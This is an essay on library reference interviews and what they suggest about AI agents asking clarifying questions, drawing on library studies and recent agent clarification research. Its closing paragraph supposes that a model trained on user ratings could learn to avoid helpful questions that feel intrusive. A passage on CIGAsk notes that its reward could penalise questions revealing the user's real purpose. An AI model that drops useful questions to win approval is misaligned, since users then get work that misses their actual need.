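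The survey left out another 677 people who asked questions at the desk, because they were minors. Many of them were probably doing schoolwork. If a third of them had brought a question from a teacher, instructors would have accounted for 54 percent of the imposed queries, and the overall share of imposed queries would have risen to about 28 percent.

The other setting was three elementary schools, where imposed queries accounted for 32 to 43 percent of children's borrowing transactions in the library. The youngest children borrowed almost entirely for themselves, but only 50 to 62.5 percent of the oldest children's borrowing was for their own purposes. These figures are for loans, not questions to a librarian, so they aren't directly comparable with the Californian survey.

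A request can also pass through more than one person. Gross describes a double imposed query, in which a teacher sets a question, the child passes it to a parent, and the parent takes it to the library. The librarian might ask the parent what the assignment is for, but the parent may know only the child's version, and the child may have misheard the teacher. The request for *Oranges and Peaches* was both an imposed query and a mistake.

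People sometimes volunteer that they are asking for someone else. In one of the chats that Radford and Connaway coded, a person explained that a political science professor needed information from a directory of magazines. Another chat opened with only "who is the state rep for nj", and the coders couldn't tell whose question it was. A librarian can ask, "Is this for you or for someone else?" If it is for someone else, the librarian next needs to find out what that person said, preferably by seeing it in writing. Librarians who help students often ask to see the assignment itself.

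The messengers in Taylor's special libraries need more delicate handling. One might be a highly competent researcher sent by a vice president for research who didn't explain why. The librarian then has to make educated guesses based on experience of the organisation, and bring the vice president into the conversation without making the messenger look bad.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "My manager wants the third-quarter figures off the website." If the figures are wrong, the manager may want them corrected. If they went up too early, the agent should hide the page and restore it later. The user may not know which is the case. The agent could ask, "Did your manager say why?" and, if the user doesn't know, suggest checking with the manager before it deletes anything.

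### When one agent passes a task to another

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, which then receive imposed queries. Library staff also had trouble with referred questions. The nonprofessionals in Halldorsson and Murfin's study referred only six of the questions they couldn't answer, and two of the six referrals succeeded. In one of the failures, the nonprofessional repeated the patron's misleading information to a professional, who accepted it without talking to the patron. In another, the nonprofessional slightly distorted the request. Halldorsson and Murfin advised whoever receives a referral to briefly interview the patron again.

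*AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined this kind of loss in a system where one agent, the orchestrator, assigns coding and other work to sub-agents in free text. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), the orchestrator had the exact name of a required data field but left it out of every message to the sub-agents. Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The analysis separates these cases from those in which the orchestrator never obtained the field name and those in which the sub-agent had it but still made an error. Another question to the user would have helped only when the orchestrator never obtained the name.

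Sometimes the first agent has nothing useful to pass on because it hasn't yet understood the task. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares a single agent that plays a game eight times and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that play once each. Each agent in the chain inherits only a 300-character note from the one before. That is enough space, since agents almost always succeeded when the researchers gave them a correct 300-character statement of the rules. The chain still did worse than the single agent, even with a stronger model. Similarly, Taylor's messenger couldn't explain a purpose he had never learned.

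Requirements can also weaken as they pass from one agent to another. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a first agent had correctly identified a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, and they varied how that condition reached a second agent. The condition was preserved every time the second agent received it directly, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat. For example, "Do not publish until the lawyers approve" might become "legal review is pending", which the second agent could mention in its report and then ignore. Giving the second agent the user's original words, or letting it ask the user questions, would prevent some of these losses.

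### How AI researchers classify faulty instructions

*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) classifies faulty instructions to language models that use software tools. The researchers gave 10 volunteers descriptions of 100 tools, for purposes ranging from sports to finance, and asked them to write an instruction that would make a model use each one. They sorted the faulty instructions among the resulting 1,000 into four types, and built a test, Noisy-ToolBench, around those types.

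| Type of fault | Share of faulty instructions | Example or description | Closest kind of library request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | An incomplete request |
| Several possible references | 11.3% | Who directed *The Matrix*, when there may be several versions | Words with several meanings |
| Incorrect information | 17.3% | A login request with a mistyped password | A request that rests on a mistake |
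| Beyond the tools available | 15.3% | A request that none of the tools can carry out | A question the library cannot answer |

The largest group has no counterpart among the four kinds of library request above. When an instruction to set an alarm leaves out the time, the agent can easily detect the gap, because the alarm tool requires a time, and can fill it by asking "What time?" A request that the agent's tools can't carry out may be clear, and the agent should say that it can't help rather than ask for more detail.

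The classification does not include indirect requests or imposed queries, probably because of how the researchers collected the instructions. The volunteers started with a tool and wrote an instruction for it, so they had no underlying need to conceal, and nobody had sent them with a question. The percentages describe the mistakes people make when they already know which tool they want, and may be quite different for people who start with a problem.

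*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer list of eight situations in which an agent should decline to act or ask for clarification. It includes missing details, ambiguous actions and inadequate tools, and adds self-contradictory instructions and high-stakes actions. The other three, tool failures, new risks and conflicting evidence, become apparent only after the agent has started work. In one task, the user asks for a briefing based on a policy file that should be the approved 2024 version. The file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent can't learn about this conflict from the instruction.

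This list has no category for indirect requests or imposed queries either. Liu and colleagues generated their tasks automatically from instructions in eight earlier tests, so again there was no person with an unstated need. The instruction to export the full customer list would pass as clear under both classifications, because it names the data and the format, the agent has a tool for the export, and the export would work.

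## Open, closed and neutral questions

Suppose a user tells an agent to export the full customer list but only wants to know how many customers renewed in March. If the agent asked, "Should the list include former customers?", the answer would settle a detail of the export without revealing what the user wants to know.

### What makes a question open

Geraldine King distinguished open from closed questions in 1972. As Radford and Connaway quote her, a question is open "when the response is left up to the respondent" and closed when the respondent can only choose among replies that the questioner provides. In Radford and Connaway's examples from chat transcripts, "How are you hoping to use this information?" is open, while "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?" is closed because it offers a choice between New Jersey's state politicians and its members of Congress.

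A question's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is open or closed. If a librarian asks whether there is a particular area of biology that interests the patron, the grammar calls for a yes or no, but most people would answer by naming the area. Pellegrino (2004), in *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual ("Chat") Reference*, calls this a "closed-for-open" question and counts it as open. "Who is your instructor?" offers no fixed choices, but Pellegrino counts it as closed because it doesn't invite the patron to say more. Auster, Lawton and Currie, in *The Development of Procedures to Analyse the Relationships Among Search Interview Techniques*, called a question closed if a few words could answer it. Because researchers define the categories differently, their percentages are not strictly comparable.

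Auster and colleagues print part of a recorded interview in which a librarian was preparing to search a database for a client. The librarian asked whether the client had ever had a computerised search done, and the client said yes. Later the librarian asked to hear a little about the topic. The client talked for 20 seconds about how the goals of school boards and teachers affect their negotiations, and the researchers counted four main concepts in the 45-word answer. But people can volunteer more than a closed question asks for. When the librarian asked whether the client knew what the search would produce, the client described the list of titles from an earlier search.

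Closed questions depend on what the librarian already suspects. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, imagines a patron who has heard a piece of music and wants to learn about the composer. A librarian might ask whether the composer is famous, Taiwanese or foreign, classical or popular, and whether the patron would like an encyclopedia or a directory. The answers would help the librarian choose a reference book, but the patron doesn't know them and may feel too embarrassed to continue. Staff guidance in ARL's *SPEC Kit 296* also warns that some patrons will pick one of the options even if they need something else.

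### Situation, gap and use

Open questions avoid this, but the reply can wander without giving the librarian anything to search for. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, recommended neutral questions, a narrower kind of open question that asks about the person's situation, the gap they face, or the use they will make of the help. The idea comes from Brenda Dervin's theory of sense-making, in which people look for information when a gap in their understanding stops them from getting on with something. Lin reports that Dervin and two colleagues had taught the method to more than 700 librarians by 1986.

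The questions below are theirs, with replies that the tenant who asked for the law books might have given:

| Aim | Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | "What are you trying to do in this situation?" | Get my deposit back from my old landlord |
| Gap | "What would you like to know about X?" | Whether he can charge me for a worn carpet |
| Use | "How are you planning to use this information?" | I want to write him a letter |

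A librarian who asks "What would you like to know about X?" assumes that X is the right subject and gets the person to narrow it. The tenant's reply gives the librarian something to look up. Her answer about how she will use the information narrows the subject less, but it suggests that she needs a short explanation and a sample letter. If she were preparing for a court hearing, she would also need the rules on evidence.

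The user who asked for the customer list could answer the gap question with "how many people renewed in March". If the agent asked about use instead, the user might say "it's for a slide tomorrow". The agent would then know that the user doesn't need a full export, but not which figure to put on the slide, so an agent might need to ask both questions.

Asking how a patron will use the material can also show that they asked for the wrong subject, although it may take more than one question. Lin retells a dialogue in which a patron asks for material on earthquakes. The librarian asks how this would help, and the patron says it would show whether China has had any. The librarian asks how knowing that would help, and learns that the patron has to write a report on a natural disaster in some country. The report could just as well be about floods, and perhaps about Japan. In this technique, which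 Dewdney and Michell call "help chaining", the librarian keeps asking what each goal is for until an answer is useful for the search.

Patrons seem willing to talk about their purposes. Lin notes that about 30 percent of what patrons said in the Norwegian conversations Nordlie studied concerned purpose or use, although the librarians rarely asked about it.

Some open questions aren't neutral, though Pellegrino found it hard to think of any and so doubted that neutral questions are a separate category. "What subject heading would you look under?" is open because it leaves the reply to the patron, but it is about the library's system rather than what the patron is trying to do, so someone who has never used a catalogue couldn't answer it.

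### Asking why

Librarians are often advised not to ask "Why do you want it?", though it is the shortest way to ask how a patron will use the information. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (Dewdney and Michell, 1997) argues that "why" is ambiguous and can therefore bring unproductive or even hostile replies. If a patron asks for birth rates over the past ten years and the librarian replies, "Why do you want those?", the patron may feel asked to justify the question. Or the patron may take it as a harmless question about causes and answer "because my teacher told me to", which is true but doesn't help the librarian.

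Many patrons also don't realise that they are in an interview, as Lin points out, so a question about their motives seems unprompted. Dewdney and Michell's main remedy is for the librarian to explain what the conversation is for, show how each question fits into it, and give a reason before asking about purpose. Indirect wording also helps. Most people will respond to "If you could tell me a little about your project, I may be able to find something more suitable", even though it isn't phrased as a question.

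Answering the stated request first often makes sense. If someone asks where the statistical journals are, Lin recommends telling them and then asking what subject they are looking into. For sensitive subjects, the librarian can describe what other people have wanted. The librarian might tell a patron who asks about HIV tests that some people compare how reliable the tests are, while others want to know when to use each one or where to get one. The patron can then choose a direction without explaining anything personal. If the patron's answer is vague, the librarian should accept it and stop asking.

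An agent that asks "Why do you want the customer list?" might seem to suspect the user of stealing it. The agent could ask for the same information and give an innocent reason for asking by saying, "What will you use the list for? I can leave out any columns you don't need."

### Do open questions get better results?

Librarians mostly ask closed questions. According to Lin, Lynch (1978) analysed 336 interviews at four public libraries and found that 90 percent of the librarians' questions were closed and 8 percent were clearly open. Chen Mu-yi (1996) put the closed share at 67 percent in Taipei's public library. Short-answer questions also predominated in White's *Questions in Reference Interviews*, which examined 610 questions from interviews before database searches. Lin regards the habit as a serious obstacle to meeting patrons' needs, but these counts don't show that open questions would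 have produced better results.

*Search interview techniques and information gain as antecedents of user satisfaction* (Auster and Lawton, 1984) tested this with an experiment. Two librarians at Canadian universities searched databases for clients, nearly all education students working on assignments. Each librarian first interviewed clients as usual. After a day's training, they conducted some interviews with mainly open questions, some with mainly closed ones, some with pauses stretched towards ten seconds, and some with almost no pauses. The researchers planned 15 interviews of each kind per librarian, or 150 in all, and later asked the clients how much they had learned and how satisfied they were.

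A conference paper by Lawton and Auster, *Variables of Search Interview Techniques as Antecedents of User Satisfaction*, gives the average satisfaction scores, on a scale that apparently ran from 5 to 25.

| Kind of interview | Amount learned | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The librarian's usual style | 7.33 | 18.4 |
| Mainly open questions | 7.16 | 19.6 |
| Mainly closed questions | 7.21 | 17.4 |
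| Longer pauses | 6.22 | 16.8 |
| Almost no pauses | 7.54 | 18.6 |

Clients were most satisfied after open questions, but the differences between the first three rows were not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The type of question made almost no difference to how much clients learned (p = 0.948). The only significant effect was that clients learned less when the librarian left longer pauses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They advised librarians to count to three after a break in the conversation.

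The experiment could have missed a real benefit because only 71 clients supplied usable satisfaction scores for the comparison of question types. Currie and Auster also report in *Online Negotiation Techniques and User Satisfaction* that the librarians asked fewer open questions than intended, even after the researchers had urged them to ask such questions. Their preliminary analysis found satisfaction of 81 out of 100 with open questions and 75 with closed ones, a relationship they described as apparently significant.

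Later accounts state the finding more strongly. The abstract of the 1984 article, which used a different statistical method, mentions a "modest effect" of question type on learning. Pellegrino cites the article as showing that patrons who are asked open questions learn more and are more satisfied. The averages in the conference paper don't support the claim about learning and only weakly support the one about satisfaction.

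Patricia Dewdney tested neutral questions in her doctoral research (1986), which Lin summarises. She recorded 332 interviews by 24 librarians at three large public libraries and surveyed 236 patrons. Eight of the librarians trained in neutral questioning, eight trained in general interview skills (mainly open questions), and eight had no training. The neutral-questioning group gave patrons more helpful information than the other groups did. But that group was no more helpful after the training than before it, so its librarians may have been better to begin with. The training did seem to make them better at asking open questions and less likely to misjudge a patron's need too early.

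Pellegrino's own study used chat transcripts from North Carolina State University in February 2004. Librarians asked a closed question in 29 of the 56 usable chats, an open question in 11, and no question in 22, with some chats containing both kinds. Pellegrino had planned to count a chat as successful if the patron thanked the librarian, but patrons did so in almost every chat, including some where the librarian found nothing. Pellegrino therefore reclassified 20 doubtful cases as "ambiguous successes".

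By that measure, 5 of the 11 chats with open questions succeeded (45 percent), compared with 31 of the 45 without (69 percent). Pellegrino found no correlation. With only 11 chats, two more successes would have raised the success rate with open questions from 45 to 64 percent. The comparison is also biased against open questions, because librarians tend to ask them when a request is difficult. One patron was researching the dialect of Long Island, and the conversation lasted nearly 50 minutes, with two lost connections. Another asked what "latest date needed" meant on a form for ordering books. The librarian explained it without asking anything, which was surely right.

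The studies don't show that librarians should ask open questions as a rule, but none of them was good enough to rule out a benefit. It may be more useful to work out when an open question is worth the extra effort.

### When the right answer is not on the list

In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the project folder". The agent might think there is a 40 percent chance that the user wants old drafts deleted, a 25 percent chance that they want files sorted into subfolders, and a 15 percent chance that they want files renamed. The remaining 20 percent is for readings the agent hasn't thought of. For example, the user might be about to share the folder with an outside contractor and want clients' names removed from the files.

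The agent could ask, "Should I delete the old drafts, sort the files or rename them?" Suppose the user takes 10 seconds to answer, and the answer always identifies the right reading if it is one of the three. If it isn't, the user picks the nearest option, as the staff guidance warned. An open question, such as "What are you getting the folder ready for?", takes 60 seconds to answer and reveals the right reading 95 percent of the time. If the agent acts on a wrong reading, the user loses 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds.

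The agent could also follow the open question with a confirmation, such as "So I should take out the clients' names and leave everything else?" Suppose this takes another 10 seconds and catches four out of five of the remaining errors.

| What the agent does | Seconds spent answering | Expected seconds lost to a wrong reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 0 | 0.60 × 1,800 = 1,080 | 1,080 |
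| Asks the closed question | 10 | 0.20 × 1,800 = 360 | 370 |
| Asks the open question | 60 | 0.05 × 1,800 = 90 | 150 |
| Asks the open question, then confirms | 70 | 0.05 × 0.20 × 1,800 = 18 | 88 |

More generally, let *q* be the chance that the right reading is on the agent's list, *r* the chance that an open question reveals it, and *L* the time lost to a wrong reading. The open question is better when (*r* − *q*) × *L* is greater than the extra time it takes to answer. Here 0.15 × *L* must be more than 50 seconds, so the open question is better only if a wrong reading would lose more than about five and a half minutes. If *q* is at least as large as *r*, the open question is never worth the extra time.

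Suppose the closed question also offers "or something else?", and half of the users whose reading is missing choose it and then take 60 seconds to explain fully. The total is 10 + 0.10 × 1,800 + 0.10 × 60 = 196 seconds, still worse than the open question. If nine out of ten of them choose it, the total falls to about 57 seconds, the best result of all. The closed question matches the open one when about 63 percent choose it. Taylor's patron with the binding posts corrected every wrong guess, but someone less sure of the subject might have settled for soldered terminals.

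The numbers are invented, and an agent can't measure the probability of something it hasn't thought of. But it can often tell whether its list is likely to be complete. If the alternatives are in the files or the catalogue, the agent or librarian can see them all. If there are only two invoices from the plumber, for example, asking which one to cancel leaves nothing out. The user's purpose isn't in the files, so any list of possible purposes is a guess. This favours an open question when the purpose could change what the agent should do, and a closed one when the agent only needs to know which of several visible things the user means.

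Some people can't answer an open question because they haven't worked out what they want. An example may get them started, but it can also narrow the reply. If a librarian asks what a patron would like to know about antique dolls and adds "Prices?", the patron may just say yes. Lin reports that a 2002 textbook by Ross and colleagues advises against such examples for this reason, but Lin thinks they are sometimes unavoidable and can help a patron think.

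Confirming takes so little time that it is worthwhile in most of these cases. In the folder example, it takes 10 seconds and saves an expected 72. A confirmation can also be a statement, like one librarian's "it sounds like you want to protest the election results", which Radford and Connaway list under verification. The patron can agree or correct it.

### Training AI models to ask useful questions

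Recent work on AI models has examined more closely what a question should be about. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied coding agents that try to fix problems reported by users of open-source software. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite 500 real reports with some information missing. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8 percent with the full reports to 23.7 percent with a sample of 700 rewrites.

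The researchers sorted the missing information into six types and estimated how much each contributed to success. Information about the error, such as the message the program displayed, scored highest, at 0.183. Details of how to make the fix scored 0.098, and descriptions of what the program should have done 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the facts people leave out most often are not the ones that matter most. According to the paper's text, expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of unclear reports and error information from 33 percent, but one of its tables reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most commonly missing information is also the most valuable, and much of their argument fails.

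A question about an important fact is useless if the user can't answer it. Few users, for example, could describe the internal state of a cache manager. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the user little guidance. The answerable questions tended to ask for things people could see or copy, such as an error message, a version number or a ten-line script that reproduces the problem.

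The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about important facts that users could supply. They tested it on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the full report:

| What the coding agent had to work with | Problems solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report only | 22.4% | None |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
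| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The full report | 41.6% | None |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three reports, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. For one report, about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting program's stretchable "glue", which an ordinary user probably wouldn't know.

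When the researchers trained the model without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4 percent. They concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. Not all of their results fit this conclusion. GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, asked answerable questions at almost the same rate as this weakened model (34 percent) and more of them overall, yet the agent solved 29.6 percent of the problems with its help. Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37 percent of the time.

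Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to what the reply is worth. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a second model that stays fixed during training. This model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it, and the reward is

0.3 × (log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it)).

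If the reply raises the probability from 20 to 60 percent, the difference in logarithms is about 1.1 and the reward is 0.33. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged gets a reward of zero. The researchers also set upper and lower limits on the difference.

In their example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a company's accounts, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly. The first question was open, but the user had no way of knowing what was missing, while the model had both years in the table.

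The model learns when to ask from a separate reward. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. On a test of financial questions, the larger of the two trained models asked about 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Before training, when a prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones (41 percent against 33).

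Despite the improvement, the trained model still asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16 percent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, about six in ten of its clarifying questions went to users whose requests were already clear.

Both projects used simulated users who always cooperated, and both started with a request that was incomplete but aimed at the right thing. They therefore test gap questions well but questions about use poorly. Suppose the person who asked about the operating loss wanted to estimate next year's tax bill, and another figure in the table would be more useful. A question that revealed this could lower the probability that the fixed model assigns to the dataset's "correct" answer, and Li and colleagues' method would then penalise the question.

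## What happens when librarians answer without asking

A library student wanted information about jet lag and left the desk with books on flying a light aircraft. Her visit was part of the Library Visit Study at the University of Western Ontario, which grew out of a class exercise meant to show future librarians what it is like to need their help. Each student chose a Canadian library and asked a question that interested them and was unrelated to their courses. Afterwards they wrote a step-by-step account, noted what had helped and what hadn't, and filled in a questionnaire.

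*The Library Visit Study* (Nilsen, 2004) compared 261 visits to reference desks, from 1991–1993 and 1998–2000, with 42 questions that students sent to library chat and email services in early 2003. A conversation counted as an interview if any member of staff asked just one clarifying question, even a closed one like "Are you writing a paper on this topic?", and even if the student had to start again with a second librarian to get it. Repeating the student's key words or pausing so that the student would say more also counted. Asking "Do you know how to use the catalogue?" did not count.

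| What happened | At a desk (261 visits) | Online (40 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff asked at least one clarifying question | 129 (49%) | 8 (20%) |
| Staff sent the student to a source without checking that it helped | 96 (37%) | 11 (28%) |
| Staff followed up, according to Nilsen's text | 94 (36%) | 12 (30%) |
| The student would return | 65% | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Two students who emailed university libraries never got a reply, which is why most of the online figures cover only 40 exchanges.

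Staff interviewed eight of the 15 students who used chat, or 53 percent, about the same rate as at the desk. All eight of those chats were with university libraries. Staff asked no questions in the 25 email exchanges that got a reply. Nilsen's conclusion gives 20 percent as the interview rate for chat, but that is the rate for chat and email combined.

The last row of the table shows willingness to return, Durrance's measure, with "not sure" counted as a no. At the desks, the rate rose from 60 percent in the first period to 69 percent in the second. Online, 11 of 15 chat users and 15 of 27 email users were willing to return. The online students had already taken a course that covered interviewing, so they may have been harder to please than the beginners who visited the desks. Nilsen (2006), in *Comparing users' perspectives of in-person and virtual reference*, used 85 online accounts and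 found lower satisfaction online than in person.

Bidwell (2007), in *Voices from the Other Side*, repeated the study with distance students in New Zealand and got worse results. Of the 58 who returned the questionnaire, 48 percent would go back to the same staff member, and only 16 percent felt the staff member had completely understood what they wanted. Half of the eligible students didn't return it, and those with unremarkable visits may have been the least likely to respond.

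### Where the help went wrong

Nilsen links dissatisfaction at the desks to three failures. Staff took the first request at face value, sent students to a source without checking that it helped, and didn't follow up.

Librarians who took a request at face value often typed words from it straight into the catalogue without speaking. When a New Zealand student asked about ulcers, the librarian did this without finding out whether the ulcers were in the mouth, the stomach or the leg, then read out a title on stomach ulcers and asked if that was the sort of thing the student wanted. Bidwell considers this a partial interview, and it can work if the patron sees the results and is bold enough to object. When another student asked for information about grapes, the librarian asked whether they were for wine, what the student wanted to know and which part of the country was involved, and so learned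 that the student wanted to grow table grapes. Some of the New Zealand students made their opening requests vague on purpose to see whether staff would question them, so these visits don't show how often ordinary patrons are vague.

Librarians call the second failure an unmonitored referral. At a desk, the librarian usually gives a call number and suggests browsing. Online, the librarian sends a list of links. One librarian in New Zealand gave a student the number 531.34 on a piece of paper and pointed at some shelves, which held nothing close to that number. The shelves were the reference section, where the student found several useful encyclopedia entries without help. Nilsen's online figure for these referrals may be too low because it leaves out cases where the librarian wrote "Here's a good site".

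A little explanation may make a referral much more useful. In a hidden test described in *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service in the Brigham Young University Library* (Hall, 1987), 15 library employees asked student assistants at the reference desks 75 questions. When the assistants handed over a source and explained how to use it, 5 of 10 questions got a complete and correct answer and 4 got a partial one. When they handed over a source without explaining it, only 2 of 16 got a complete answer, and 6 got a wrong one. But the assistants may have explained the sources they knew best, so their knowledge could account for some of the difference.

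About two thirds of the students at the desks probably left without anyone checking whether they had what they needed. Nilsen's table lists 36 percent of desk visits and 30 percent of online exchanges under "lack of follow-up", but the text says these are the shares in which staff *did* follow up, and the conclusion says they failed to do so in 70 percent of online exchanges. The text is probably right, because Bidwell reports that staff clearly asked a follow-up question in 36.4 percent of the 77 visits covered by the first published part of the Canadian study.

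Staff can follow up by telling the patron to come back if the book doesn't help. One New Zealand student said that returning without such an invitation would have felt uncomfortable. The librarians who answered emails often signed off with "Hope this helps!", which, as Nilsen points out, does little to encourage patrons to write back if it didn't. A follow-up question can make up for a missing interview, as long as the mistake can still be corrected.

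### The Maryland surveys

The Maryland State Department of Education measured how accurate librarians' answers were, which Nilsen's 2004 paper did not. It ran four hidden surveys of public libraries, using more than 11,000 questions in all. Dyson (1999) describes them on behalf of the department in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*. In 1983, researchers asked each of 60 library branches the same 40 questions, half in person and half by phone, for a total of 2,400. Staff answered 55 percent correctly.

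The researchers also recorded what the librarians did and looked for factors associated with correct answers. They found no association with the size of the collection, the number of staff, how busy the library was or how long the conversation lasted. Arthur notes in *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department* that a few basic reference books held all the answers, which may be why a bigger collection didn't help. Correct answers were most strongly associated with librarians probing, paraphrasing, asking open questions, seeming interested in and comfortable with the question, and following up.

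Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published these results in *Improving Reference Service* (1985), and Bidwell quotes their main figures:

| What the librarian did | Correct answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Found out the specific question behind a broad request | 62% | 0% when the librarian did not |
| Showed interest in the question | 76% | 33% among those who showed least interest |
| Asked "Does this answer your question?" | 76% | 52% when the librarian did not |

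Librarians rarely did the last two. They showed interest in 14 percent of encounters and asked a follow-up question in 12 percent.

The department then designed a three-day workshop and trained more than 200 staff from 14 library systems. The staff practised on real patrons' questions, taking turns as librarian, patron and observer, and later coached one another at work. When the researchers surveyed the same 60 branches again, trained staff answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and untrained staff answered 60 percent correctly. By 1994 the lowest-scoring library system scored higher than the best system had in 1983.

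### Does asking cause better results?

The associations in the table are weak evidence that these behaviours lead to correct answers, because knowing the answer could instead lead to the behaviours. A librarian who has just found the right page is more likely to ask "Does this answer your question?" than one who is offering a guess. Librarians may also seem more interested in questions they know how to answer.

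The zero in the first row comes from what Gers and Seward called escalator questions, in which a librarian had to question the proxy to learn the specific need. A librarian who didn't ask had almost no chance of answering correctly. The result shows that asking matters when a patron's need is hidden, but not how often needs are hidden, because the researchers chose the questions.

Other studies give a rough idea of how much asking might help. Suppose that staff who uncover a hidden need answer correctly 62 percent of the time, as in Maryland, and that staff who don't uncover it never do. In Lynch's 1978 study of public libraries, 13 percent of first requests were not what the patron needed. Questioning everyone instead of no one would then raise the share of correct answers by 0.13 × 62, or about 8 percentage points. Cole's 1941 figures would give about 13 points in academic libraries and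 less than one in public ones. The gains would be smaller if some staff already ask, and larger if the original counts missed some hidden needs.

The training results are better evidence because they compare two groups after one had changed what it did. Dyson attributes the 17-point gap to the training, but doesn't mention assigning staff to it at random, and library systems that were keen to improve may have been more willing to send people. Dyson also doesn't give the two groups' separate scores from before the training. If both groups started at 55 percent, the trained group gained 22 points and the untrained group 5, so the training accounts for 17. If the trained group started at 60 and the untrained group at 50, they gained 17 and 10, so the training accounts for only 7.

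The workshop also taught several behaviours at once. It probably helped staff give more correct answers, but we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from asking clarifying questions rather than from, say, checking the answer at the end.

The Library Visit Study is weaker still as evidence about causes. Nilsen gives the share of students who had an interview and the share who would return, but not how many fell into both groups. Online, 26 students would return and only 8 had an interview, so at least 18 of the 34 who had none would still return. At the desks, about 170 would return and 129 had an interview, so at least about 41 of the 132 who had none would return. Some of those students may have asked for exactly what they wanted.

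Willingness to return also doesn't closely follow the number of interviews. The interview rate was 29 points lower online than at the desks, yet willingness to return was only 3 points lower in the 2004 figures. In New Zealand, only 11 of 59 students reported having no interview, far fewer than in Canada, but the New Zealand students were less willing to return. Bidwell relied on what students chose to mention, so the two interview rates aren't strictly comparable. A study of chat in Ontario also seems to contradict the idea that skipping the interview leaves people dissatisfied.

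The jet lag story still describes a failure. The evidence supports asking when there is some sign that the request and the need differ, but a librarian can't use it to determine what would be lost by answering a plain request directly.

### Why trained staff skip the interview

Time pressure is the most obvious reason librarians skip the interview. Nilsen and Ross (2006) report that the interview has almost disappeared from online reference, partly because librarians feel they must reply quickly. The evidence on whether busy staff give worse help is mixed. In Maryland, busyness made no difference to accuracy. But in a 1984 study of academic libraries by Murfin and Bunge, which Bidwell cites, busy librarians who only gave directions succeeded at most 38 percent of the time, while those who had time to join in the search reached 75 to 80 percent in some cases. Joining in the search involves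 more than asking a question, so the study doesn't show how much a quick interview at a busy desk would help.

An AI assistant usually has no queue of people waiting, but it is still under pressure to skip questions because the user wants the task done. Work that depends on a question may have to wait until the user answers. Someone who leaves an agent to sort files overnight won't be pleased to find in the morning that it stopped to ask a question and left the files unsorted.

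Typing a question is more work for librarians than asking it aloud, and emailing a follow-up question may delay the answer by a day. Writing also lacks tone of voice, and one student took the phrase "There should be some information on" to mean that the librarian was exasperated with her for not looking harder. Nilsen and Ross also blame the basic forms that libraries used for email questions. A better form could have collected some of the missing details before a librarian saw the request.

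An AI model can write a question in a second or two, so the librarian's reason for not writing one, the effort of typing, largely doesn't apply. The user still has to type a reply and may have to find the facts first, which is a reason to make the question easy to answer.

Some requests don't seem to need an interview. In the Brigham Young test, 15 of the questions were deliberately broad. The student assistants questioned the proxy in all 5 cases that began with something like "I need information", but in only 5 of the 10 that asked where to find a particular book or part of the library. The assistants evidently knew how to ask, but Hall suggests that they either missed the subtler cases or were unwilling to question people who sounded well informed.

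Agents face this problem constantly because most of their instructions, like the one to export the full customer list, sound as specific as a request for a particular book. Unlike a librarian, an agent can't see when the person asking looks lost.

Fear of prying is a plausible reason, but the evidence for it is thin. Hall's second explanation, that librarians are reluctant to question someone who seems competent, is similar but not quite the same. One of Bidwell's accounts is more suggestive. A student asked for information on women's health, and the librarian showed her the catalogue and asked whether she wanted something in particular. When the student said breast cancer, the librarian said "Oh", told her to type both words in as keywords, and left to help someone else. Bidwell saw discomfort in this, but another patron had just come to the desk, so the librarian may have been in a hurry.

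An AI assistant is less likely than a librarian to avoid a question out of embarrassment, but the user might still find the question intrusive or worry about who can read the answer. If developers train a model on users' ratings, and users give lower ratings to questions that feel nosy, the model could learn to avoid those questions, much as a tactful librarian does, even when asking would help.

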